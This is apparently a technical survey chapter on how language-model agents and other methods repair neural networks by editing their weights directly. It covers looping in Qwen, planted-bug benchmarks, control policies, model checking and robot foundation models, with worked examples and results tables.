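Most of the repairs described so far follow a fixed procedure, and an engineer has to know which procedure suits the fault. A language-model agent can work out which one to use by running a short program, reading the output and deciding what to run next. Ropinski and Kranz used such agents to edit image classifiers, but they told the agents what to change and supplied labelled examples. Other researchers have tested whether an agent can also find the fault.

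Much of this work responds to *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published on 2 November. In weight-space programming, a language model reads and writes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tasks that included naming the game a network had learned to play, repairing faulty networks and writing new ones.

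Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra read printed weights without tools only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For language models, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and in the best-known experiment it could also run the model. Honnibal objects to presenting reading weights and writing programs to analyse them as a single ability, because human engineers write such programs too.

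### Repairing a stalled car policy

In *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), one of the faulty networks drove a simulated car that had to jump over a strip on the ground. The car needed to back up first to gain speed, but it drove straight at the ramp and stalled. It failed in all 256 rollouts before the repair. Astra received the policy's 171,664 weights as text, along with a record of one failed rollout. It changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, with no chance to test its work. The repaired policy succeeded in all 1,024 test rollouts.

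According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), a repeat of the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Astra used a few units in each layer to build a separate path through the network. This path takes over at the ramp and switches off once the car has cleared it, returning control to the original policy. The repair therefore adds a missing manoeuvre and leaves most of the learned policy in place. Astra changed about 6,000 weights, but a smaller change would have been enough. In a repeat of the experiment for *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5.5 repaired the car by changing 387 weights.

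Kundu's own test cases gave a less reassuring result in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The faulty policy always pushed right. Opus correctly found that the last layer favoured pushing right in every state and that the engine was too weak for this to succeed. All five of its repairs raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. Each made one unit compute tanh(k·velocity), where k was 1,000 in four repairs and 10,000 in the other. The unit's output is close to 1 when the car moves right and close to −1 when it moves left, and the repaired policy used it to push in the direction of motion.

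A second policy made a simulated spacecraft hover without landing. The best repair landed it between the flags in 85.6% of rollouts, but Opus did this by rebuilding, from memory, a controller that comes with the simulator. Nine of the ten repairs in the two tasks switched off the trained units and ran a textbook controller in their place. Kundu calls them "grafted controllers, not repairs". They fix the failure, but they discard whatever else the network had learned and depend on the agent knowing a good controller for the task.

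### How one edit stopped reasoning loops

The result that attracted the most attention concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode, it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its output limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics. They gave Astra practice problems, Python access to the weights and 50 forward passes, each of which could run the model on a large batch of text. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible issue but did not explain how to fix it.

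Barry (2026) explains the edit step by step in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* Astra first wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair made up of a passage of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight texts and recorded the residual stream, to which every layer adds. It then subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u in which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

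The next step was to find what pushes the residual stream in that direction. In each layer, a block of neurons with activations hⱼ adds

Σ hⱼ·wⱼ

to the residual stream, where wⱼ is the column of weights leading out of neuron j. The product uᵀwⱼ measures how far the column points along u, and so how strongly the neuron pushes towards looping when it is active. Astra replaced each selected column with

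wⱼ − α·(uᵀwⱼ)·u

For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, with u = (1, 0) and a column w = (0.5, 2). With α = 1, the column becomes (0, 2) and no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, it becomes (−2.5, 2), which pushes away from looping five times as hard as the original pushed towards it. The second number stays at 2 in both cases.

Astra tried different values of α on two of the model's layers, 15 and 19, and measured accuracy on practice problems.

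| Columns changed in each layer | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | about 9% |
| all 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| all 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| all 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

An edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%, which is good evidence that u is involved in the looping. For the final edit, Astra chose the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model. The edit to each layer is rank-one, like those Santurkar and colleagues used on image classifiers.

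Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results on three tests.

| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The practice problems contained only mathematics, so the improvement on instructions makes sense if the edit stopped a general tendency to loop. The work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to recover. The outcome varied a lot between attempts. Maier notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once with each budget, and that the run with 25 forward passes reached just 14.1% on MATH-500.

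Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the original model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode switched off, which is the default setting. An engineer could have improved the model's answers much more simply by changing this setting instead of the weights. The experiment is still informative about debugging, because Astra traced a failure to a particular direction in the network and corrected it there.

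### Other edits that work as well

In Kundu's replication, Opus 5.5 raised the same model from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% on MATH-500, using 10, 25 or 50 forward passes. It did so without looking for a loop direction. All its edits acted at the very end of the network, where the model turns the residual stream into a score zᵢ for each possible next token. The program that runs the model then draws a token at random, with probabilities proportional to

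exp(zᵢ/T)

T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2 and T is 1, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving every score has the same effect as raising T to 2, and changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. A model stuck in a loop gives a high score to the text it has just repeated, so flatter probabilities make it more likely to write something else. Opus flattened the probabilities by scaling the network's final normalisation step. It also adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning.

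Kundu then tested the scaling by itself. It raised the MATH-500 score to only 20.9–22.1%, about a third of the total gain, but accounted for nearly all the improvement in following instructions. Much of an apparent repair to the model's reasoning can therefore be a change in how randomly it chooses words. This control is easy to run and would be sensible to include whenever an edit seems to improve a language model that loops.

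Barry showed that software could also replace most of Astra's search. Finding u had taken Astra about 15 minutes, and deciding which columns to change and by how much had taken about 8 hours. The edit adds (v·h)·u to the residual stream at each token, where v contains one number for each column. The push should be strong on looping text and weak on productive text, which gives a linear program much like those used for provable repair:

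minimise Σ|vⱼ| subject to v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance to productive text. Minimising the sum of sizes tends to set most of the vⱼ to exactly 0, so the solver chooses which columns to change as well as by how much. No v satisfied every inequality, so Barry let the solver violate some of them with a penalty, and the result carries no guarantee. Barry then solved the problem again using only the eight most influential columns in each layer.

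| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | about 130,000 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | about 16,300 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction found automatically | about 16,300 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

On MATH-500, Astra's edit scored 50.9% in Barry's tests, and the linear program scored 51.7% using the same direction and changing an eighth as many weights. Each solution took about a minute. But Barry already knew that the fault was looping and used the two layers that Astra had chosen. The automatic direction, which came from the model's own answers after a simple program sorted them into looping and productive text, worked slightly less well. Wang and colleagues likewise found that Astra's short invented passages gave a substantially better direction than the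 model's real answers. They regard the edit as activation steering whose strength depends on the current text.

Ordinary gradient training can also stop the loops. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on the model's own correct answers. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, two to nine minutes of training raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%. Under Takehi's settings, with the full token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's full-strength edits scored 45.6–45.7%. Syed's edits did better at every limit up to 16,000 tokens. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's reached 62.2%, so neither edit alone had removed the whole problem.

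### Recognising a network or guessing

An agent can repair a network without understanding it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit may raise a test score because the agent searched well. The paper also notes that Takehi's prompts for the game networks labelled each input, for example as the agent or an obstacle, and that the first layer's weights corresponded directly to positions on the board. This helped Astra a good deal in naming all four games.

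Kundu checked for guessing by including untrained networks, and Opus correctly identified all ten. Opus also had to find the attention heads that copy text from earlier in a passage, in small language models with their input and output layers removed. In all 15 runs, its answers included the head that Kundu had measured as the main copier.

Opus did much worse on questions about training data. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, including ten with models trained on Python code or on Japanese written in Latin letters. Kundu also tested networks that had learned simple control tasks, adding unused inputs and actions so that the number of each would not reveal the task. In 47 of 56 runs, Opus named a well-known benchmark with the same number of inputs and actions as the padded network. In the second of two versions of this test, Opus was right in all seven responses that mentioned the padding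 or unused inputs and wrong in all 21 that did not.

These mistakes matter when the fault comes from the data. An agent that falls back on familiar datasets could blame data the network never saw, and its explanation might still sound convincing. Engineers who have the training records should check them before acting on such a diagnosis.

### Bugs that hide one another

To test whether agents can debug networks in general, researchers have planted bugs in working ones, so they know what the agent should find. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) did this for *Bench the Weights*, a set of 42 public networks with 1 million to 230 million weights. Most process language or classify images. Each has two or three bugs, which together affect at most 3% of its weights.

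An agent designed the bugs and tested them against three requirements. The altered weights had to look normal, and the agent had to be able to restore the network exactly with the tools available to a solver. Simple workarounds, such as refitting a layer, had to recover less than half of the lost performance. Undoing any single bug had to recover less than a fifth, so the bugs mask each other.

The repaired braking policy, y = 2.5·relu(v − d) + 1.5·relu(b) − 2, illustrates how this can happen. One bug reverses the subtraction, so the first unit computes relu(d − v). Another swaps the coefficients 2.5 and 1.5. The table gives y for four inputs.

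| Input | Right action | Both bugs | Subtraction fixed | Swap fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3, d = 2, b = 1 | brake | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| v = 2, d = 2, b = 0 | do not brake | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| v = 3, d = 2, b = 0 | brake | −2 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| v = 2, d = 2, b = 1 | do not brake | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct decisions | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Fixing either bug alone leaves the score at two out of four. An engineer who keeps only changes that raise the score would undo the first correct fix and never reach the second.

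Agents in the benchmark had 25 minutes of working time and 50 forward passes, and could not compute gradients. Nobody told them that the network had been altered, but they did see the original's score, presented as that of another network with the same architecture. Faro and colleagues measured recovery, the share of lost performance that a repair wins back:

recovery = (repaired − modified) / (original − modified)

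For example, if bugs lower a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and a repair raises it to 49%, the recovery is (49 − 12)/(71 − 12), or 63%. A repair can achieve full recovery without restoring the original weights, since reordering a network's units leaves its function unchanged.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% on average and solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems, counting a problem as solved if recovery was at least 75%. GPT-6.2 Sol came second with 49%, and most of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%. Opus 5.5, which had done well in Kundu's experiments, recovered only 16%. Individual results were usually near 0% or near 100%, as one would expect when bugs mask each other. Eleven of the problems went unsolved.

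Most agents found the bugs. They more often failed later, by undoing a correct edit because the score had not yet changed. The best runs kept such edits and compared the network's behaviour on the same inputs before and after each change, which can reveal progress that the score does not. In the braking example, fixing the subtraction raises y in the third row from −2 to −0.5, closer to the correct side of 0, even though the car still fails to brake.

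More time helped considerably. On nine of the problems, Google's Gemini 4 Neon recovered 11% in five minutes, 25% in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours, so the benchmark may underestimate what agents can do for an engineer who can wait. Greater reasoning effort had no consistent effect. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved 29% of the problems, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved 73% in November.

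These bugs are easier than many real ones because a correct version of the network can always be recovered from the weights. The bugs only move, reorder or change the sign of what the network has learned. When a network has instead learned a shortcut from its training data, the weights contain no correct version to recover.

### When a script is enough

In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked whether an ordinary script could do the agent's job. They planted faults of the kind that occur when engineers move an image network to a new system. Some faults changed the incoming image, for instance by rotating it or inverting its brightness. Others left weights stored in the wrong order or changed how the system reads the outputs.

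Editing the weights can undo many of these faults even when the weights are sound. Earlier, a new sensor reported the braking policy's distance in feet instead of metres. One metre is about 3.28 feet, so replacing relu(v − d) with relu(v − 0.305·d) corrects the policy without touching the sensor. For an inverted image, each pixel x arrives as x′ = 1 − x. A neuron that should compute w·x + c can instead compute

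w·(1 − x′) + c = −w·x′ + (w + c)

The repair reverses the sign of the weight and adds the old weight to the constant. Other faults can be undone by repeating them. If a converter has flipped a grid of weights, flipping it again restores the original. A random reordering of 256 channels is much harder to undo, because the agent has to work out where each channel belongs.

Opus 5.5 repaired 123 of 162 faulty networks, counting a repair only if it recovered at least 80% of the lost performance. It edited none of the 21 sound networks. None of its edits lowered a score by more than 0.03 points, while fine-tuning often did more harm. In one early round the agent knew that a fault existed, but in all later rounds it had to decide whether one did.

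After the main tests, Li and colleagues wrote a script based on what they had learned about the faults and the agent's solutions. On 48 faulty networks for segmentation and object detection, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33. The agent therefore added little once the kinds of fault were known. But on five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 networks, while the same script repaired four. The agent's main advantage over a script is that it can diagnose a fault nobody has prepared for. Engineers can then turn its solution into a script for later use.

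The agent repaired the network in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. It diagnosed faults best when the network contained a reliable record of its normal activations. Many image networks store the average and spread of activations from training, so an agent can look for the first layer where the current values differ. On a vision transformer without such a record, the agent missed faults that lowered accuracy by one to three points, but it stopped missing them when given reference values. It also had trouble when the first fault hid a second one, as in Bench the Weights.

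Li and colleagues recommend a script for known kinds of fault and an agent for unknown ones, provided the network has a reference. If the original network is available, engineers should compare the deployed copy with it before trying either method.

### Removing obstacles and adding abilities

The edit to Qwen removed an obstacle that kept the model from finishing its answers. Takehi and colleagues also tried Gemma 3 270M, a small language model that rarely loops, but Astra raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Kundu's edits to the same model did not help either. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could uncover an ability but not add one the model lacked.

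Hennara and colleagues tested this on tasks with several different causes of failure. They had Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can also process images, to improve how it reads handwriting and documents and answers visual mathematics questions. They did twelve runs across six tasks and kept the final test data on a separate machine.

On English documents, the best edit reduced the character error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per character of correct text, from 0.67 to 0.36. The model had often started its answer in a web-page format, and the edit made it choose a better one. On English handwriting, the reference transcriptions put a space before punctuation. An edit that added these spaces cut word errors by about 40% but barely changed character errors. Both edits changed how the model wrote down what it had read. Where a simple rule could correct the format after the model had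 answered, the rule did at least as well as the edit on practice data.

Arabic handwriting was different because the model could hardly read the script. The best edit made its output more consistent and lowered the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66, but did not correct the misreadings. A second run with more forward passes raised the error rate to 0.90. Further training teaches small models to read Arabic, so retraining is more promising for this kind of failure.

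The mathematics runs went wrong because the practice score favored short answers. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds were cut off. The agent made the model more concise, which raised accuracy on held-out practice questions by 4.3 percentage points. On the harder questions in the private test, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1%, because shorter answers left out reasoning those questions needed.

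Some edits that seem to add an ability make an existing one easier to use. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) started with language models that could do certain tasks when given examples in the prompt, and had agents edit the models to do those tasks without examples. In most of the successful edits, the agents measured how the examples changed the model's activations and wrote that change into the weights. The edited models matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on the same examples, but did worse when the wording changed.

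An agent can add a new ability to a network if it knows an algorithm for it. Kundu's MountainCar repairs used a rule for pushing in the direction of motion. Astra also wrote a Breakout network from scratch that calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Maier reports that it scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network trained for 500 million steps. Nobody has a comparably short rule for reading handwriting, which may be why edits have improved handwriting recognition so little.

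Agents are also poor at recognising when an edit cannot work. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested this in *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks, and found that leading agents could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Hennara's agent had a similar problem with Arabic tables: with 10 forward passes it submitted no change, but with 30 it submitted an edit that had already lowered the score on its own held-out practice data. The linear programs used for provable repair, by contrast, can prove that no change to a given layer will meet the specification.

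## Repairing policies that act over many steps

When a policy controls a car or a robot, correcting one decision changes the situations that follow. The decision that needs correcting may also come long before a crash.

Suppose the repaired braking policy, y = 2.5·relu(v − d) + 1.5·relu(b) − 2, controls a car approaching a stopped vehicle whose brake lights are off. At each step, braking lowers the car's speed v by 1, and the car then moves v closer. It crashes if the distance d falls to 0 or below. A car that brakes at every step from speed 5 travels 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 before it stops, so it has to start braking while d is above 10.

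| Step | v | d | The policy | Can braking still prevent the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | does not brake | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | does not brake | no |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | brakes | no |

The policy brakes at step 3 but still hits the car. It should have braked at step 1, but the specification used so far forbids braking at that step because v − d is below 0. A policy can therefore meet a requirement on each individual decision and still crash.

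Correcting step 1 alone does not prevent the crash. If the car brakes there, it reaches v = 4, d = 8, a state that never occurred in the failed run. The policy then fails to brake twice more, and the car crashes.

The policy should brake whenever d is at most v(v + 1)/2, because if it waits another step, no braking can prevent a crash. It should therefore brake at v = 5, d = 15, where v − d is −10, but not at v = 2, d = 4, where v − d is −2. No threshold on v − d can produce both decisions, so the policy needs a new feature as well as new weights.

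### Working backwards from the crash

For most systems, there is no known formula for the states in which failure is unavoidable, and calculating all of them can be impossible in practice. Kresse and colleagues' repair procedure, ReachECO, calculates only as many as it needs. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each.

A program follows the reachable states forward until some are about to become unsafe, and tries other actions there. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. In the braking example, both actions at step 3 lead to a crash. Braking twice from step 2 brings d to 0, which is also a crash. Braking three times from step 1 leaves the car at v = 2, d = 3, so the program changes the actions in the cells along that route. It then resumes the forward check from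 the first step the change affects.

Two failures may need different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO keeps the constraints from all earlier repairs and looks for a set of actions that satisfies them together. Cells outside the repair keep their original actions. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. If it tries every available action, it finds a repair whenever one exists under its overestimate of the reachable states.

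ReachECO repaired controllers that had failed verification in three simulated control tasks. These controllers are trained by gradient descent but convert exactly into logic circuits, so single cells can be patched. An ordinary network has no such cells, so an engineer would first have to replace it with one of these controllers.

New dangers can appear after deployment, such as an obstacle in a robot's path. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) addresses this with a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The method first tries to repair the certificate near the obstacle while keeping the policy fixed. If that fails, it also changes the policy there.

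### Measuring where a run was lost

If chance plays no part, every failed run of a solvable task has exactly one first fatal step, which is the first step after which no sequence of actions can succeed. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves this for agents that use websites. In the braking example, the first fatal step is step 1.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest step where correcting one action turns failure into success, with the same agents continuing from there. The braking run has no such step, because the policy still crashes after any single correction. An engineer who saw this result would look for a wrong rule instead of an isolated bad action.

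Many policies act partly at random, so the same state can lead to success or failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, therefore measure blame as a fall in the probability of success. They restart an agent repeatedly from the state it had reached after step t, and V(t) is the share of restarts that succeed. The share of blame for step t is

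ρ(t) = (V(t − 1) − V(t)) / V(0)

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success at the start of a run. Step 4 lowers this to 15%, step 9 lowers it to 0, and the other steps don't change it. Step 4 caused 45 of the 60 points lost, so it gets 75% of the blame, and step 9 gets 25%. The shares in a failed run always add up to 100%, and a step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

Shen and colleagues applied this to 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using an average of 331 restarts per run. They asked four language models to read each run and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success, V, fell most. At 66% of the steps the models chose, V had not fallen at all. In calculations from the recorded runs, restarting at the steps chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the steps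 the models chose did not raise it.

Early mistakes are particularly hard to find by reading. The diagnostic tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) found 19–26% of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a coding run, but 54–57% of those near the middle. After an early error, the whole run rests on a false assumption, so there is no contrast between good steps and bad ones.

A restart requires recovering the exact state. Shen and colleagues did this for 70 of the 94 runs they tried, but it is usually much harder with a physical robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) instead has a model inspect recordings of failed robot rollouts to find moments to intervene. The model may look at what happened later, but it must justify each intervention with evidence from that moment or earlier, because the repaired policy will not have later information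 when it acts.

### Finding a better action

An engineer who knows which step went wrong must still work out what the policy should have done. A misclassified photograph has a correct label, but there may be no recorded example of the right action in a state that only a faulty policy reaches.

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that explores an environment by trying actions and backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The states it backs up to are called boundary states. Some continuations from them fail, but the program has found at least one that succeeds. In the video game Super Mario Bros., such a state might be just before a pit. The program then lets the policy take over at each boundary state and checks whether the policy avoids unsafe states for a set number of steps.

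Tappler and colleagues produced examples for the repair with a genetic algorithm, which altered and recombined the successful route into many others. They kept the parts of these routes that passed near the policy's failures, then retrained the policy on a mixture of these examples and its own play. They raised the share of examples gradually from zero to half to avoid an abrupt change.

In a grid world with lava, this repair method reduced the share of failed tests from 16% to 0.62%, while training the original policy for longer did not reduce it. Policies for Super Mario Bros. were harder to repair. On one level, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but caused so many new ones that the policy became less safe overall. A second repair covering both the old and new failures fixed most of them, though one test still failed in three of five repeats. On another level, the policy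 passed nearly all the tests after the first repair, but the character then died at a place that none of the tests covered.

A robot can also collect corrections during a run. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a separate skill takes over where the policy gets stuck, completes that stage and returns control. Only the successful corrections become training data, because the rest of the run contains the mistakes that made them necessary. The corrections start from difficult states that a demonstration from a clean starting position might never reach.

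When trying out actions is slow or dangerous, a predictive model can take the place of the search. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, present a method called SARP that trains a policy to keep the model's predictions within safe limits. In simplified form, it minimises

‖π(s) − π₀(s)‖² + λ·g + (μ/2)·g²

where π₀ is the original policy and π the repaired one. The first term keeps their actions similar. The number g is the amount by which the predicted outcome exceeds the limit, or 0 if it does not. If the model predicts a pressure of 58 and the limit is 50, for instance, g is 8. The program raises the penalties λ and μ until the policy meets the limit in every recorded state.

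Majd and colleagues used SARP on a simulated hospital robot that had learned from half an hour of human driving. A second network, trained on three hours of random movement, predicted collisions. After the repair, the robot reached its goal in 98.1% of test runs, up from 68.7%. Two reinforcement learning methods designed for safety needed at least 15 more hours of simulated driving to come close.

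The quality of the repair depends on the accuracy of the predictions. When the collision model was less than 96% accurate, the robot reached its goal less than 90% of the time. The hospital model also predicted only one step ahead. That would be too late for the braking policy, because a one-step prediction first shows the crash at step 3. For a prosthetic lower leg, Majd and colleagues used predictions 30 steps ahead. The repair kept pressure on the heel below the chosen limit in walking tests, but only one person took part.

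### When a better average match makes a policy worse

Sometimes an expert's decisions are available only as summaries. Suppose a hotel expert charges $150 on busy nights and $100 on quiet ones, and half of all nights are busy. A policy that swaps the two prices still charges each one half the time, so its mix of prices matches the expert's even though it charges the wrong price every night.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, tested repair from such summaries in a hotel-pricing simulator. The policy was a table of prices instead of a network. A fixed pricing rule served as the expert, and a language model edited the table to make it behave more like the rule. The model was given only the differences between the two sets of prices in each of 12 regions, defined by time, rooms available and market conditions. It was not given the rule, the rule's price in any particular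 state, or the revenue.

Zhu and Chang measured the mismatch between two mixes of prices as

D = Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are how often the policy and the expert choose price a. D is 0 for identical mixes and 2 for mixes with no price in common. They calculated it over all 5,000 test runs together and also within each run.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Mismatch over all runs | Average mismatch within a run |
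|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Tree search | $98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 |
| Direct conversion of the summaries | $107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| Language-model editor | $108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 |
| Expert rule | $108.75 | 0 | 0 |

Tree search, which looked for edits without a language model, matched the expert's overall mix best but earned less than the original policy. Giving similar searches about five times as many attempts improved the match to between 0.074 and 0.090, but revenue was still at most $99.70. VIPER avoids part of this problem by giving more weight to states where a mistake loses a lot of reward, but it needs an estimate of that loss.

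The regional detail was essential. When Zhu and Chang shuffled the summaries among regions, the language-model editor still reached an overall mismatch of 0.294, but revenue fell to $94.30. This test used far fewer attempts than the main one, which may explain some of the fall. Converting the correct summaries directly into prices, without a language model, recovered most of the lost revenue, which suggests much of the benefit came from the summaries.

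### Computing the probability of a safe run

With a complete model of the environment, a program can calculate how often a policy meets a requirement over whole runs. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) combines this calculation with language models that write and edit small policy networks.

The requirements use an operator called "until". A run satisfies φ U ψ if ψ becomes true at some point and φ is true at every step before then. For example,

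P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

means that, with probability at least 0.99, a robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. A robot that stands still forever does not satisfy this, because it never reaches the goal.

Suppose that at each step the robot has a 10% chance of reaching the goal and a 1% chance of colliding, and otherwise stays in the same situation. If p is the probability of reaching the goal without a collision, then p = 0.1 + 0.89p, so p is about 0.909 and the robot fails the requirement. Storm, the model checker that Gross used, makes this kind of calculation for every state the policy can reach.

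In the main test, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

In one run, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a network that chose an optimal action in 37.9% of the listed states but met the requirement with probability 1. DeepSeek then edited the weights using a list of states where the network's action was not optimal. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After Storm detected the failure, DeepSeek received the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and its next edit restored the probability to 1.

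Accuracy was misleading because it counted every listed state equally, including those the taxi never reaches. The remaining 1.6% was at most about 110 states, but a wrong action on the taxi's route can make every run fail. Two other taxi networks chose optimal actions in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with certainty.

All six runs with the fuel requirement produced a network that met it. The run above was the only one of the study's 24 that needed a repair after model checking. It shows that the check is useful, but a single repair is little evidence of how reliably a language model can use the feedback. The check also covers only the behavior specified in the property. For example, of six networks that always completed two jobs, two never completed a third.

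Gross's networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the environments had at most 16,496 states with known rules. The language models wrote these networks from scratch. Gross proposes using the same feedback to repair trained policies, but has not tested this.

### Robots that misread an instruction

Robots that work from camera images rarely have such a complete model, so researchers test repairs in many simulated runs. Several teams have edited π0.5, a model that turns images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements.

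One version of π0.5 could turn on a stove when given the usual instruction, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, asked GPT-6 Astra to correct such failures. It changed the model's embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token. For an unfamiliar token i, it wrote

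E′ᵢ = (1 − α)·Eᵢ + α·Ē

where Eᵢ is the original row and Ē is the row of a familiar word such as "stove", or the average of several such rows. With α = 1 the new row replaces the old one completely, and with α = 0.5 it is halfway between them.

The best of three attempts changed 65 rows. On 335 new instructions that contained an edited token, the edit raised the success rate from 74.3% to 87.5%, fixing 48 runs and breaking 4. Results for the other 430 instructions did not change, and the edit cannot directly affect them because the model reads a row only when its token appears.

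Moving the same rows equally far in random directions did not help. Replacing them completely with Astra's chosen words produced most of the improvement, which supports the diagnosis that the robot had the skill but misread the wording. Rewriting the instructions before they reach the robot might work as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two.

A misreading can also show up partway through a task. Another version of π0.5, told to put the cube and then the banana in a bowl, picked up the cube but dropped it before reaching the bowl. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, replayed 21 of these decisions with different wordings. Placing "in the bowl" directly after "cube" prevented nearly all the drops, so the robot had apparently applied the phrase only to the banana. They then calculated an edit that made the original wording affect the network's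 language layers as the clearer wording did. Successes rose from 27 to 106 in 128 new runs, as the edit fixed 81 runs that had failed and broke 2 that had succeeded.

The location of the correction in the network mattered greatly. Correcting the final action layer prevented 19 of the 21 recorded drops, but the edited policy failed all 64 full runs. In 94% of them, it closed the gripper at the start, before the arm had reached anything. The edit that fixed the recorded decisions had also damaged the decisions that had to come before them.

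### Adding a recovery movement

Other robot failures are physical, such as a hammer slipping in the gripper and missing, or the gripper stopping just above a bell. In the Siemens study *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to repair failures in which π0.5 repeatedly got stuck in the same way.

Opus looked for a pattern of activity that marked the stuck state. It then rewired two neurons that were almost never active, one for each arm, to respond to this pattern and add a corrective movement. Only six of the 73,728 neurons it surveyed in the original model were inactive enough to use. Each repair changed about 6,000 of the model's 3.35 billion weights.

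| Task | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 of 200 | 13 of 200 |
| Press a bell | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| Put objects in a basket | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 of 505 | 37 of 505 |

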